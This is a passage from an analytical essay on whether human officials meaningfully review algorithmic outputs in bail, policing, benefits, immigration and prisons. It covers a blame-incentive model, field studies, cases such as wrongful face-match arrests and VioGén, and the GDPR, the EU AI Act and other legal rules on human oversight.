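An officer may also follow an output that she believes is wrong, because following it is safer for her. A small model makes this precise. Let q be the probability, in her own judgment, that the output is wrong. Let F be the blame she would receive for following a wrong output, and O the blame for overriding a right one. If she follows it, her expected blame is q × F. If she overrides it, her expected blame is (1 − q) × O. Overriding is the safer choice for her only if

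**(1 − q) × O < q × F, which means q > O/(O + F)**

Suppose an officer wants to minimize the blame she expects. If she would be blamed equally for overriding a correct output and for following a wrong one, she should override as soon as she thinks the output is more likely wrong than right. If overriding a correct output would bring four times as much blame, she needs to be 80% sure that the output is wrong. At 70% she would follow it, and in ten such cases she would be wrong about seven times. She would not be biased, since she knows that the output is probably wrong.

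An officer could easily expect more blame for wrongly overriding the system than for wrongly following it. If she followed it, she did what her colleagues would have done and can blame the software, but if she overrode it, the mistake is in her own name. She can also expect less blame for wrongly following the system if nobody is likely to discover the mistake. A bail judge, for example, can expect much more blame for wrongly releasing a defendant with a high risk score than for wrongly jailing him. If the judge jails him because of the score, the judge will never learn that he would have behaved well. If the judge releases him and he attacks someone, the newspapers may report it.

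When the score is low, by contrast, a judge who ignores it and jails a harmless man will probably not be blamed, so O is close to zero and even a slight doubt is enough to justify overriding. The model therefore predicts that judges who care only about blame will follow harsh advice and resist lenient advice. A lenient recommendation can still have some effect by reducing F, because the judge can put part of the blame on it. The economist Alex Albright found signs of this among bail judges in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions more common in borderline cases, as one would expect if they reduced the blame judges faced for leniency.

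The same reasoning explains why officers stop checking. Suppose that a check would show for certain whether the output is right, and that it takes C units of time and trouble, measured on the same scale as blame. If the officer would otherwise follow the output, the check is worth it to her only if C is less than q × F, the chance that the output is wrong times the blame for following a wrong output. Say that following a wrong match would bring her 100 units of blame and that a phone call to check it takes two units of trouble. If one match in 20 is wrong, the call spares her five units of blame on average, so she makes it. If the police buy a better system and only one match in 100 is wrong, the call spares her one unit, so she does not. Some of the benefit of the better system is then lost, because she no longer catches the remaining errors, and each wrongful arrest is as bad for the person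 arrested as it was before.

Agencies may have little incentive to correct this, because even minimal human review can apparently make their decisions look fair. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to judge the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human judge's. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, although the effect was weaker in some groups.

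The model leaves out the officer's conscience. Most officers do not want to arrest innocent people, and one can add that reluctance to F. The model also treats q as given, but an officer who benefits from deferring may persuade herself that the system is probably right.

### Judges and call screeners who went their own way

Ben Green concluded in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. Yet in several studies of real decisions, officials did not defer much to the algorithms.

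Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran what they believe was the first randomised trial of risk scores with a working judge, and described it in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The trial, in Wisconsin, used the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants on nine factors. It covered 1,891 cases. In a randomly selected group, the judge received the scores and a recommendation before deciding on release, and in the rest the judge received neither. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, decisions agreed with the recommendation 70% of the time when it was available, but error rates did not differ significantly between the two groups.

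Agreement of 70% does not show that the judge deferred to the score, because a judge would often have reached the same decision without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same trial and found that decisions about cash bail would have been less accurate if the score had replaced the judge. More people who did not need that incentive to behave would have been required to post cash.

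One trial cannot show how judges in general respond, and the experiment itself may have affected the result. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) sets out a model in which a judge responds more to a tool the more often she sees it. If that is right, a trial that withholds the tool in some cases will underestimate the tool's influence in a court that uses it in every case.

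A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions across the state. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that judges changed how they set bail at first, but the share of defendants they released rose only slightly, and over the next few years they drifted back towards their old habits. In Virginia, too, the influence of risk scores declined over time. Many lawyers fear the opposite, that officials will gradually stop thinking for themselves.

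The best evidence that officials can catch a model's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a risk score for each report of child abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared these with the scores it should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Needing approval makes overriding harder, so under the incentive model they should have deferred more. They evidently had good enough information, or cared enough about the children, to override the recommendations anyway.

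Most of these results concern simple tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that American courts mainly use scores based on a few weighted factors, and a judge can largely work out such a score from the file. A judge who knows that a score is mostly age and criminal record has little reason to be impressed by it. The results may not apply to a system that searches billions of photographs or writes a fluent legal argument.

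Two recent field experiments used language models. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive an AI assistant with training in how to use it, the assistant with only general training, or general training alone. Districts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases. In a district with the median share of such judges, the increase was 6.3%, and appeals fell slightly. This is encouraging, but appeals reveal only the errors that somebody contests, and the experiment did not test what judges do when the assistant gets the law wrong. Training in how to use the assistant may have reduced the risk from such mistakes, because it led judges to use the assistant more to improve and summarise text and less to answer open-ended legal questions, where its answers are harder to verify.

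An officer's opinion that a tool helps her is weak evidence that it does. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), Magesh, Martin and colleagues worked with the officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. A language model drafted questions for them to put to claimants and employers. The officials rated it highly, and the questions were substantially better than those in old files. But officials in a control group, who worked on the same kind of test cases without the model, did just as well and took no longer. Without the control group, the agency would have credited the software with an improvement that probably came from the test conditions.

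### Relying too much and too little

The Allegheny staff had information that the model lacked, including what the caller had said, and could notice when a score did not fit it. Many of the Los Angeles caseworkers did not know the relevant rule and had nothing to compare the chatbot's answer with. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because wrong suggestions did the most damage on the easy questions. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers may lack the confidence to override a chatbot even when they would have answered correctly alone. An officer therefore needs both information the model lacks and enough confidence in her own knowledge to act on it.

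Authority probably matters as well. A judge is used to disagreeing with people and has little to fear from ignoring a score. A new constable with a match on her handset has a few seconds to decide, doesn't know the man in front of her, is using a system that is nearly always right, and will have to explain to her sergeant if she lets him go. Almost everything that encourages over-reliance is present, so the courtroom studies offer little reassurance that she would question the match.

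Under-reliance is easier to miss, because an official who ignores good advice looks independent. When the physicians in the skin disease experiment were wrong and the model was right, they still rejected its answer 36% of the time. Under-reliance harms people too, since a family may get the wrong amount of food stamps if a caseworker rejects correct advice.

Some apparent under-reliance on models is disagreement about aims. A risk score predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, but a judge passing sentence also has to consider how serious the crime was. She can accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation based on it. The override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether officials trust a model too little or too much.

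People who override a model improve on its decisions only if they do so in the right cases. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2025) examined this for 62 American bail judges, in a study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. Some judges looked beyond the algorithm's score and made better decisions than it did. They were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge. Other judges also looked beyond the score but did worse than the algorithm. They were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial.

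## Cases where officers followed the machine

Real cases are harder to interpret than experiments. They usually come to light long after the event, through a lawsuit, a newspaper or an inspector, and the file rarely records what the officer was thinking. It is more likely to show whether the officer could check the output and whether she did. Some officers had no way to check, others could have checked but did not, and a few checked and still accepted an output that was wrong. Telling officers to be more careful can help only those who have something to check the output against.

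### Dutch parents and the unexplained score

The Dutch state pays childcare benefit in advance, based on parents' estimates of their income and childcare hours, and the tax authority checks the claims. From 2013 the authority used a risk classification model that, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), scored applications by their risk of inaccuracy. Staff had to review the highest-scoring applications by hand, but nobody told them why the model had given an application a high score.

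A caseworker who did not know why the model had given a family a high score could still read the file and ask for contracts and invoices, but she could not test the suspicion. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. A caseworker who could see that this had raised a family's score would have had a reason to discount it. Without that information, she could only look for anything wrong with the claim, and a determined search through a year of childcare paperwork will often find something.

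If a parent had failed to pay even a small part of her own share of the childcare costs, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit. The highest administrative court accepted this until October 2019. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) probably puts too much of the blame for false fraud accusations against tens of thousands of parents on the model's design. In the investigation that first exposed the scandal, officials had stopped payments to hundreds of parents because they all used the same childminding agency, a decision that required no machine learning. Officials' use of the model brought more families into a process that was already treating people harshly, but it is unclear how many.

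At least one official objected. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a 2017 memo that the authority had wronged parents and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside. She later became the junior minister responsible for the compensation.

Most of those who answered for the scandal were politicians. The junior finance minister, Menno Snel, resigned in December 2019. A year later a parliamentary committee reported that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised the tax authority, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021, but the prime minister, Mark Rutte, stayed in office after his party won the election two months later. Prosecutors decided against a criminal investigation of the tax authority. The data protection regulator fined it €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, but the money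 stayed within the state. Ministers apologised and promised each wronged parent at least €30,000.

Ministers therefore had to explain the policy, but that did not tell a parent why her own file was flagged. Her caseworker did not know the reason either, so probably could not have told her much. Governments have continued to use risk profiling. Amnesty International's 2026 *Amnesty report finds automated risk profiling systems breach human rights* lists Dutch social fraud detection, Danish benefit investigations and French residence permits among its examples.

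### Arrests after a face match

Police who receive a face match can usually check it against alibis, phone records or fingerprints. For The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), reporters investigated whether American police do so. They identified 75 departments that used face recognition, of which 40 shared records of cases that had led to arrests. The records of 17 departments were not detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Among the other 23, the reporters found that 15, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules.

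The Post summarises this as nearly two-thirds of departments, which is correct for the 23 with good records. Among all 40, the share is at least 38%. Neither figure measures how many arrests police made this way, because a department needed only one such case to be counted.

The best-documented case began in December 2020, when two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform outside St. Louis. Months later Matthew Shute, a transit detective, took a blurred picture of one attacker, who wore a hood and a surgical mask, and ran it through software that searches police mugshots. The software returned several candidates, including Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old with no apparent connection to the scene. The city's policy warned officers that such results are "nonscientific" and should not be the sole basis for any decision, and the program's manual said the software needed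 a high-quality image.

In what looked like a check, the police then showed Feldman photographs of six men in August 2021. Feldman, who had a brain injury from the attack, told them he remembered very little. He discarded Gatlin's picture and pointed to another man, then said he was unsure. A city detective, Matthew Welle, encouraged him to picture the two men in stocking caps. Feldman picked Gatlin, and Welle had him sign the photograph. This identification was the only evidence the police had when they filed their complaint, which said only that Gatlin "has been identified".

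Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. His lawyer learned how the police had conducted the line-up because an officer mentioned in a deposition that he had filmed it. A judge watched the video in February 2024 and immediately excluded the identification. When the lawyer questioned Shute at that hearing, Shute said he did not believe the line-up was a reliable way to identify a suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month, and Gatlin sued in January 2025. The county police told the Post that they train officers to find independent evidence and require supervisors to review these cases.

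Jason Vernau's arrest in Miami is different because the software identified him correctly. In 2024 police were looking for a man who had cashed a fraudulent $36,000 cheque, and face recognition matched Vernau to the bank's security footage. But the bank's investigator had sent police the wrong clip, which showed Vernau cashing a legitimate $1,500 cheque. According to his lawyer, the police never checked the time of the transaction or his accounts. He spent three days in jail. As in the Lipps case, an officer who had confirmed the match would still have arrested an innocent person. The Miami police department said it had opened an internal investigation.

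Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks for robbery in 2019 although they had DNA and fingerprints from the scene that implicated another man. The town paid Parks $300,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

All these officers could have checked the machine's output. The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit depended partly on a human check. Jennifer Coulson, a trained image examiner for the state of Michigan, went through hundreds of photographs that the software had returned and picked out his. She later said in a deposition that his lips, cheeks and facial hair matched those of a watch thief on a shop's security video. Coulson was attentive, but she was wrong because she relied on the same resemblance as the software.

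The Michigan State Police would not discuss Coulson's mistake, but said that corroborating a lead is the investigators' job. Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to require officers to gather independent evidence before seeking a warrant for a suspect identified by AI. This requirement is a better remedy than more training in comparing faces, but it works only if someone enforces it. St. Louis already had a similar rule when police arrested Gatlin.

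Some officials defend the practice. In Florence, Kentucky, police arrested people in four cases without independent corroboration. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still open when the Post published. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, said, "We have to allow officers to use common sense and available methods". An unchecked match can be right, as the guilty plea shows, but an investigation that starts from wrongful arrests will find few such matches.

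As of January 2025, The Washington Post knew of eight wrongful arrests involving facial recognition. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* brings the number to at least 14. The real total is probably higher, because many defendants never find out that software was involved. The Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) found that police had arrested hundreds of people after face matches and seldom told them about the software.

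### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. The school's cameras were connected to Omnilert, a system that searches video for objects that look like guns. Omnilert's monitoring staff had to approve an alert first. The school district's safety staff then had to validate or cancel it, and only they were supposed to call the police.

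Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. Omnilert issued the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06 two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed it and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal, who had received the alert only for information, reported it to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Allen said in WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* that about eight police cars came and that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him.

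Maryland's inspector general for education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. Three people had already rejected the image, but the inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message. The principal said she noticed the message only after police told her they had cleared the grounds.

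Omnilert's monitoring staff checked the software's alert and agreed with it. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports the students' allegation that the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%. If the staff saw that number before the picture, it may have anchored their judgment. The principal could have checked whether the alert was still active. Under school rules, she was supposed to deal with the central safety office, and she apparently tried to reach it, but the police came anyway.

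The officers who drew their guns are harder to judge. A report of a person with a weapon sounds like a witness's account, so if nobody told them that it came from software, or that the district had cancelled the alert, they had little reason to ask. In their complaint, the students fault how officials communicated and acted on the cancellation. According to the Banner, ten of the 15 people who received the Omnilert notification worked for the county police, so some people in the department probably had information that the officers at the school needed.

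The inspector general's figures also suggest that an alert by itself was weak evidence of a threat. Matthews reports that Omnilert's staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts they forwarded to the district over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police, or fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's original flags. The students' lawsuit overstates the problem by treating the other 99% of forwarded alerts as false positives, since some involved replica guns or other objects that deserved a look. But a principal who knew how rarely forwarded alerts required a call to the police would have had good reason to expect a cancellation.

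The Baltimore Banner reported earlier that Omnilert and the district said the technology had worked as intended. That description is strange, given that the evening ended with guns pointed at teenagers, but it is true in the narrow sense that the software raised a possible threat and people reviewed it. ArcaMax reported that the county police supported their officers' actions and pointed out that the principal had made contact after the cancellation.

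The district said it would adopt the inspector general's recommendations, which included more training and a review of how many people receive alerts. It had retrained all its administrators in November 2025. The inspector general could not confirm that they had attended the original training, because the district produced no attendance logs.

The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software analyzes objects and not a person's race. The grandfather of Allen, who is Black, still disputes this finding. A system can ignore race and still make more mistakes about one group, so a comparison of false alerts by race would be better evidence than a description of the software's design.

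Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They want damages and an order barring the district from using the system until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them. Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools*, quotes their claim that officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". This claim is hard to reconcile with the two-minute cancellation. The students have a stronger point about what happened afterwards, because the protocol had no reliable way to stop someone from acting on an alert that the reviewers had rejected.

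### Mobile Fortify and the birth certificate

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gives its officers a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches about 200 million images. According to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, the app can return the person's name, date of birth and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation. Officers were told to use it on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to a leaked email quoted in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

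Other agencies at least tell officers to treat a match as a lead. Common Dreams reported that Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said they had also told the committee that an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicates the person is not a citizen. This is Thompson's account of what officials said, not the text of an order. If it is accurate, ICE has allowed officers to disregard evidence that could expose a false match.

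A birth certificate has no photograph and anyone can carry somebody else's, so ICE could reasonably want to look into one, but that doesn't justify ignoring it. The app also makes mistakes. A Customs and Border Protection official testified about a woman whom officers had detained in Oregon in 2025 and scanned with the app. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that the app returned two different names, both wrong. Even without any knowledge of face recognition, the officers could tell that the two results couldn't both be definitive.

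Nobody outside the government knows how often officers have followed the app when a person's documents contradicted it, so most of these stops cannot be placed among the three patterns. The number of stops is probably large. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes agents using Mobile Fortify throughout an operation in Minnesota. The city of Minneapolis estimates that the operation led to 4,000 arrests. ICE also plans to give local police a face recognition app for verifying immigration status. More than a thousand agencies could receive it, according to *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026), and some local police already had access by June 2026, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026).

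### Spain's domestic violence scores

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer answers questions about the case in a system called VioGén. The system calculates the risk of another attack, and the officer arranges protection to match, ranging from occasional discreet checks by officers at the lowest levels to an alarm button and much closer protection at the highest. Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén since its early stages, calls it a "simple algorithm" that gives more weight to the factors that studies have linked to repeat violence. He would not disclose the formula, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

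Spanish police officers may raise the VioGén risk score if they think the danger is greater. They kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, according to Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, which concludes that the decision "is being left to an algorithm". AlgorithmWatch traces the 95% figure to a 2014 study, though people still quote it as if it described Spanish police today. Spain introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, in 2025.

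The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case behind one of those unchanged scores. Lobna Hemid went to the police in Madrid in 2022 after her husband beat her, and told them that he regularly punched and kicked her. An officer clicked through 35 yes-or-no questions, and VioGén rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating and she went home. Seven weeks later her husband stabbed her to death.

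The officer had heard her account and could have raised the score, so the police could have checked the rating. There is no record of what they thought about it. They may have accepted it without thinking, or they may have considered the beatings and decided that the questionnaire already accounted for them. In the second case, they would have exercised judgment but made a mistake. The same uncertainty applies to the 95%.

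VioGén has two features that make agreement even harder to interpret. The system calculates the score from the officer's own answers, so she has already made some judgments about the case, and it would be surprising if she often rejected the result. She also cannot lower the score, so if she thinks it is too high, her disagreement looks the same as agreement.

Police in the Basque Country use a different questionnaire under a similar rule, which lets them raise the result but never lower it. An official told AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* that they normally raise it. If that is right, officers do not inevitably defer to such a score, and a police force's practice may matter as much as an officer's psychology. This is weak evidence, though, because it compares one official's description with a statistic.

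It is also hard to tell how many deaths better checking would have prevented. The Star's article reports a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of whom had negligible or low scores. Most women in the system have low scores, so many of the killings would come from that group even if the scores ranked risk quite well. It matters more how many of the 55 had told police something that should have led an officer to raise the score, as Hemid arguably had.

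The designers reply that trust in the score is partly a good thing. López-Ossorio told ABC News in Australia that officers who are very experienced with the tool tend to trust it, and that it significantly reduces the bias in their own judgments. Officers who assessed every woman by instinct might well do worse, but the ministry has not made it easy for outsiders to find out. Eticas had offered a free, confidential audit several times since 2018, and the ministry welcomed the idea but did nothing. Eticas then audited VioGén from outside. It reports that 80% of the women it interviewed had problems with the system and that only 35% knew their risk score, so the rest could not tell an officer if their score was too low.

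### Prison scores in Catalonia

Catalan prisons have used the RisCanvi system since 2009 to estimate the risk that an inmate will be violent or reoffend. Prison professionals assess each inmate on a list of risk factors, and the system calculates the scores. The professionals can disagree with the result, and they or a judge decide on release. In the great majority of cases, the professionals' evaluation seems to match the algorithm's, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*.

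Eticas Foundation's *RisCanvi, an algorithm* infers that people "simply accept by default" what the system produces. The record does not establish this, because the professionals could be either checking the output carefully and agreeing with it or not checking it at all. As with VioGén, they supply the information behind the score, and unlike a constable with a face match, they may have known the inmate for years.

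What would happen without the tool is also disputed. According to Eticas Foundation's *e-Riscanvi*, the Catalan authorities said that a 16-month trial had raised the reliability of predictions from 67% with professional judgment alone to 75% with the algorithm's support. Eticas also cites a Catalan study of 410 prisoners on temporary release in 2010, in which 42.7% of those RisCanvi had rated a medium or high risk for violence did not reoffend. The sample was small, and a medium score is not necessarily wrong because the prisoner did not reoffend.

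The computer scientist Castillo Ocaranza has studied RisCanvi and found it about as accurate as human experts and more lenient than prison officials. If so, an official who follows it by default may release more people than he would on his own judgment. Deference is just as much a problem for accountability when it favours the inmate, but critics who want officials to rely on their own judgment should expect some officials to be harsher.

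Two audits examined the RisCanvi algorithm. Euronews (2024) reports that the Eticas audit relied on data from 2015. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, a psychologist who helped design RisCanvi, replied that the tool had changed substantially since then and that from 2016 it distinguished between types of violence. The audit firm Dribia, which had access to official data for 2015 to 2020, found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality, but it found that the algorithm failed to detect that inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend. A prison professional who knew of this weakness would have a specific reason to question a low score for a 25-year-old who had been violent in prison.

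Sometimes officers had no score to follow. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022, and that 5,785 of them had no valid assessment at the time. Staff had either not assessed them or had let the assessment expire after six months. The Catalan government planned to update the algorithm in 2025, but an update would not help with prisoners whom staff had not assessed.

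### British caseworkers and Polish job centres

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends migrants' cases for enforcement or other action. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about it through freedom of information requests and publicised them in 2024. According to the documents, officials had to explain their decision in writing, but only if they rejected a recommendation. Accepting one therefore took less work, and the experiments on effort suggest that some officials will accept recommendations for that reason. Privacy International feared that officials would rubber-stamp them.

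The Home Office replied that IPIC uses rules written by people rather than machine learning, that it only helps to prioritise work, and that a human remains responsible for every decision. The first point does not answer the objection, because a caseworker can defer to a rule as easily as to a model. The documents describe how officials are supposed to use the tool, but not whether they checked its output in individual cases.

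From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer-scored questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The profile determined what help someone could get, and people in the third received very little. Clerks met each person face to face and could change the profile. Official figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, showed that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. Explanations included a lack of time, fear of supervisors' reactions, and a belief that the computer was objective.

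If those explanations are right, many Polish clerks could have checked and did not, although a national figure cannot show that this was true of any particular clerk. The system ended because of a legal challenge by Poland's human rights commissioner, not because of the clerks' conduct. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that an act of parliament, rather than a ministerial regulation, should have set out what data job centres could collect for profiling. The government abolished the profiles in 2019.

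## What makes human review meaningful, and how to test it

The Polish job centre clerks who hardly ever changed a profile would have passed a legal test that required only that a human take part in the decision. Some lawmakers and regulators therefore ask for "meaningful" human review, in which the reviewer has the authority, information, skill and time to reach a different decision, and uses them. An agency can show from its manuals and rotas that its officers have these things, but it has to run a test to find out whether they use them. None of the 41 policies that Green surveyed in 2022 required such a test before an agency started using a system.

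### Decisions "based solely" on a machine

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's general data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most to public agencies. The safeguards must at least let people ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the decision.

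Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a benefits agency could try to avoid it by having a caseworker click "accept" on every recommendation. European data protection regulators said in 2018 guidance that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture". They expected the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, wrote in 2020 that a decision does not escape Article 22 just because a human has rubber-stamped it.

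The EU's highest court went further in the case of a German woman identified as OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but said the weight of each factor was a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

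In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges were worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

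An officer's signature may therefore protect an agency less than it expects. If caseworkers nearly always follow a fraud score, the score could count as the decision even though a caseworker signs every letter, and the agency would need a law that authorises it. This is an inference, because the case concerned a private company and the court did not define "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the judges relied on the German court's description of what lenders do, which is something the parties in another case could dispute for years. The GDPR does not cover police investigations, but a separate EU directive similarly restricts automated decisions there.

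Britain has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions came into force in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires decision-makers to consider how far profiling produced the decision, and it lets ministers specify in regulations what counts. It also allows many more automated decisions than before, as long as the agency tells the person and lets them respond, contest the decision and have a human review it. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, including the biometric data used in a face match.

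A British agency whose human check is doubtful can now either admit that the decision is automated and provide the safeguards, or say that its officers are meaningfully involved and omit the safeguards. This gives it a reason to claim more human involvement than it can prove.

California has the clearest definition of the three. Under its privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology, a human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses must comply from January 2027. The rules don't apply to police forces or benefits agencies, but either could easily adopt the definition as a checklist.

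### Passengers flagged by a computer

Airlines send passenger records to special police units in each EU country. The units' computers compare the records with databases of wanted people and with preset criteria for suspicious journeys. A Belgian human rights group challenged the system, and in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) the Court of Justice of the EU let it continue but narrowed it considerably.

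According to IEU Monitoring's summary, the police units may not use machine learning that can change the assessment process without human intervention or review. A person must also review every hit individually. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, explains that each country must set "objective review criteria" that allow its officials to verify a hit. Passengers must be able to decide with full knowledge of the facts whether to go to court.

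Requiring criteria is better than just telling officers to consider a hit carefully, because nobody can tell afterwards whether an officer was careful. If the criteria say that the date of birth must match as well as the name, and that the reviewer must confirm that the police still want the person, a supervisor can see whether the reviewer did both.

In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects to relying on human review at all. It cites the European Commission's own finding that five out of six people the automated analysis flagged were wrongly identified, and argues that such an analysis is unsuitable for fighting terrorism. That is a fair criticism of the software, but the finding also suggests that the reviewers were useful, since somebody had to check the hits to learn that most were wrong.

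The reviewers also had the advantage of knowing that most hits were wrong, which gave them a strong reason to look closely at each one. A constable in London has less reason to do so, because only about one in 100 face recognition alerts there is wrong. Human review may therefore work best on systems so inaccurate that an agency should hesitate to use them.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats many systems used in policing, border control and benefits as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on human oversight, which is mainly about design. The supplier of a high-risk system must build it so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, which is a modest goal because a person can know about a bias and still have it.

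Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in it. It also bars police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a face search of recorded images. The Fargo police adopted a similar rule after the Lipps case.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, such as live face recognition. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer catches 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both miss a false match 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so the pair catches 51%. But the reviewers are looking at the same two faces, and a lookalike who fools one will often fool the other. The pair's real catch rate is probably between 30% and 51%,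 and it will be near 30% if the second reviewer can see the first one's decision.

Police, border, migration and asylum authorities are exempt from this rule if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception is understandable, since a constable on patrol may not have a second trained person to ask, but these authorities are also the most likely to detain somebody because of a match.

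In December 2026 neither article applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems discussed here. A system already in use by then will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly, but public authorities must bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation sets the 2030 date in its paragraph on older systems, so a police force that introduces a new system in 2028 will probably have to comply from the start, although the law firm Cooley lists 2030 as the deadline for public authorities' systems in general.

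### Canada's visa triage

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires agencies to fill in a questionnaire about each system, and the resulting score puts the system at one of four impact levels. In the 2021 version that Green quotes, a human must make the final decision if the likely impact is high or very high. Whether a human must decide therefore depends on how the agency answers questions about its own system.

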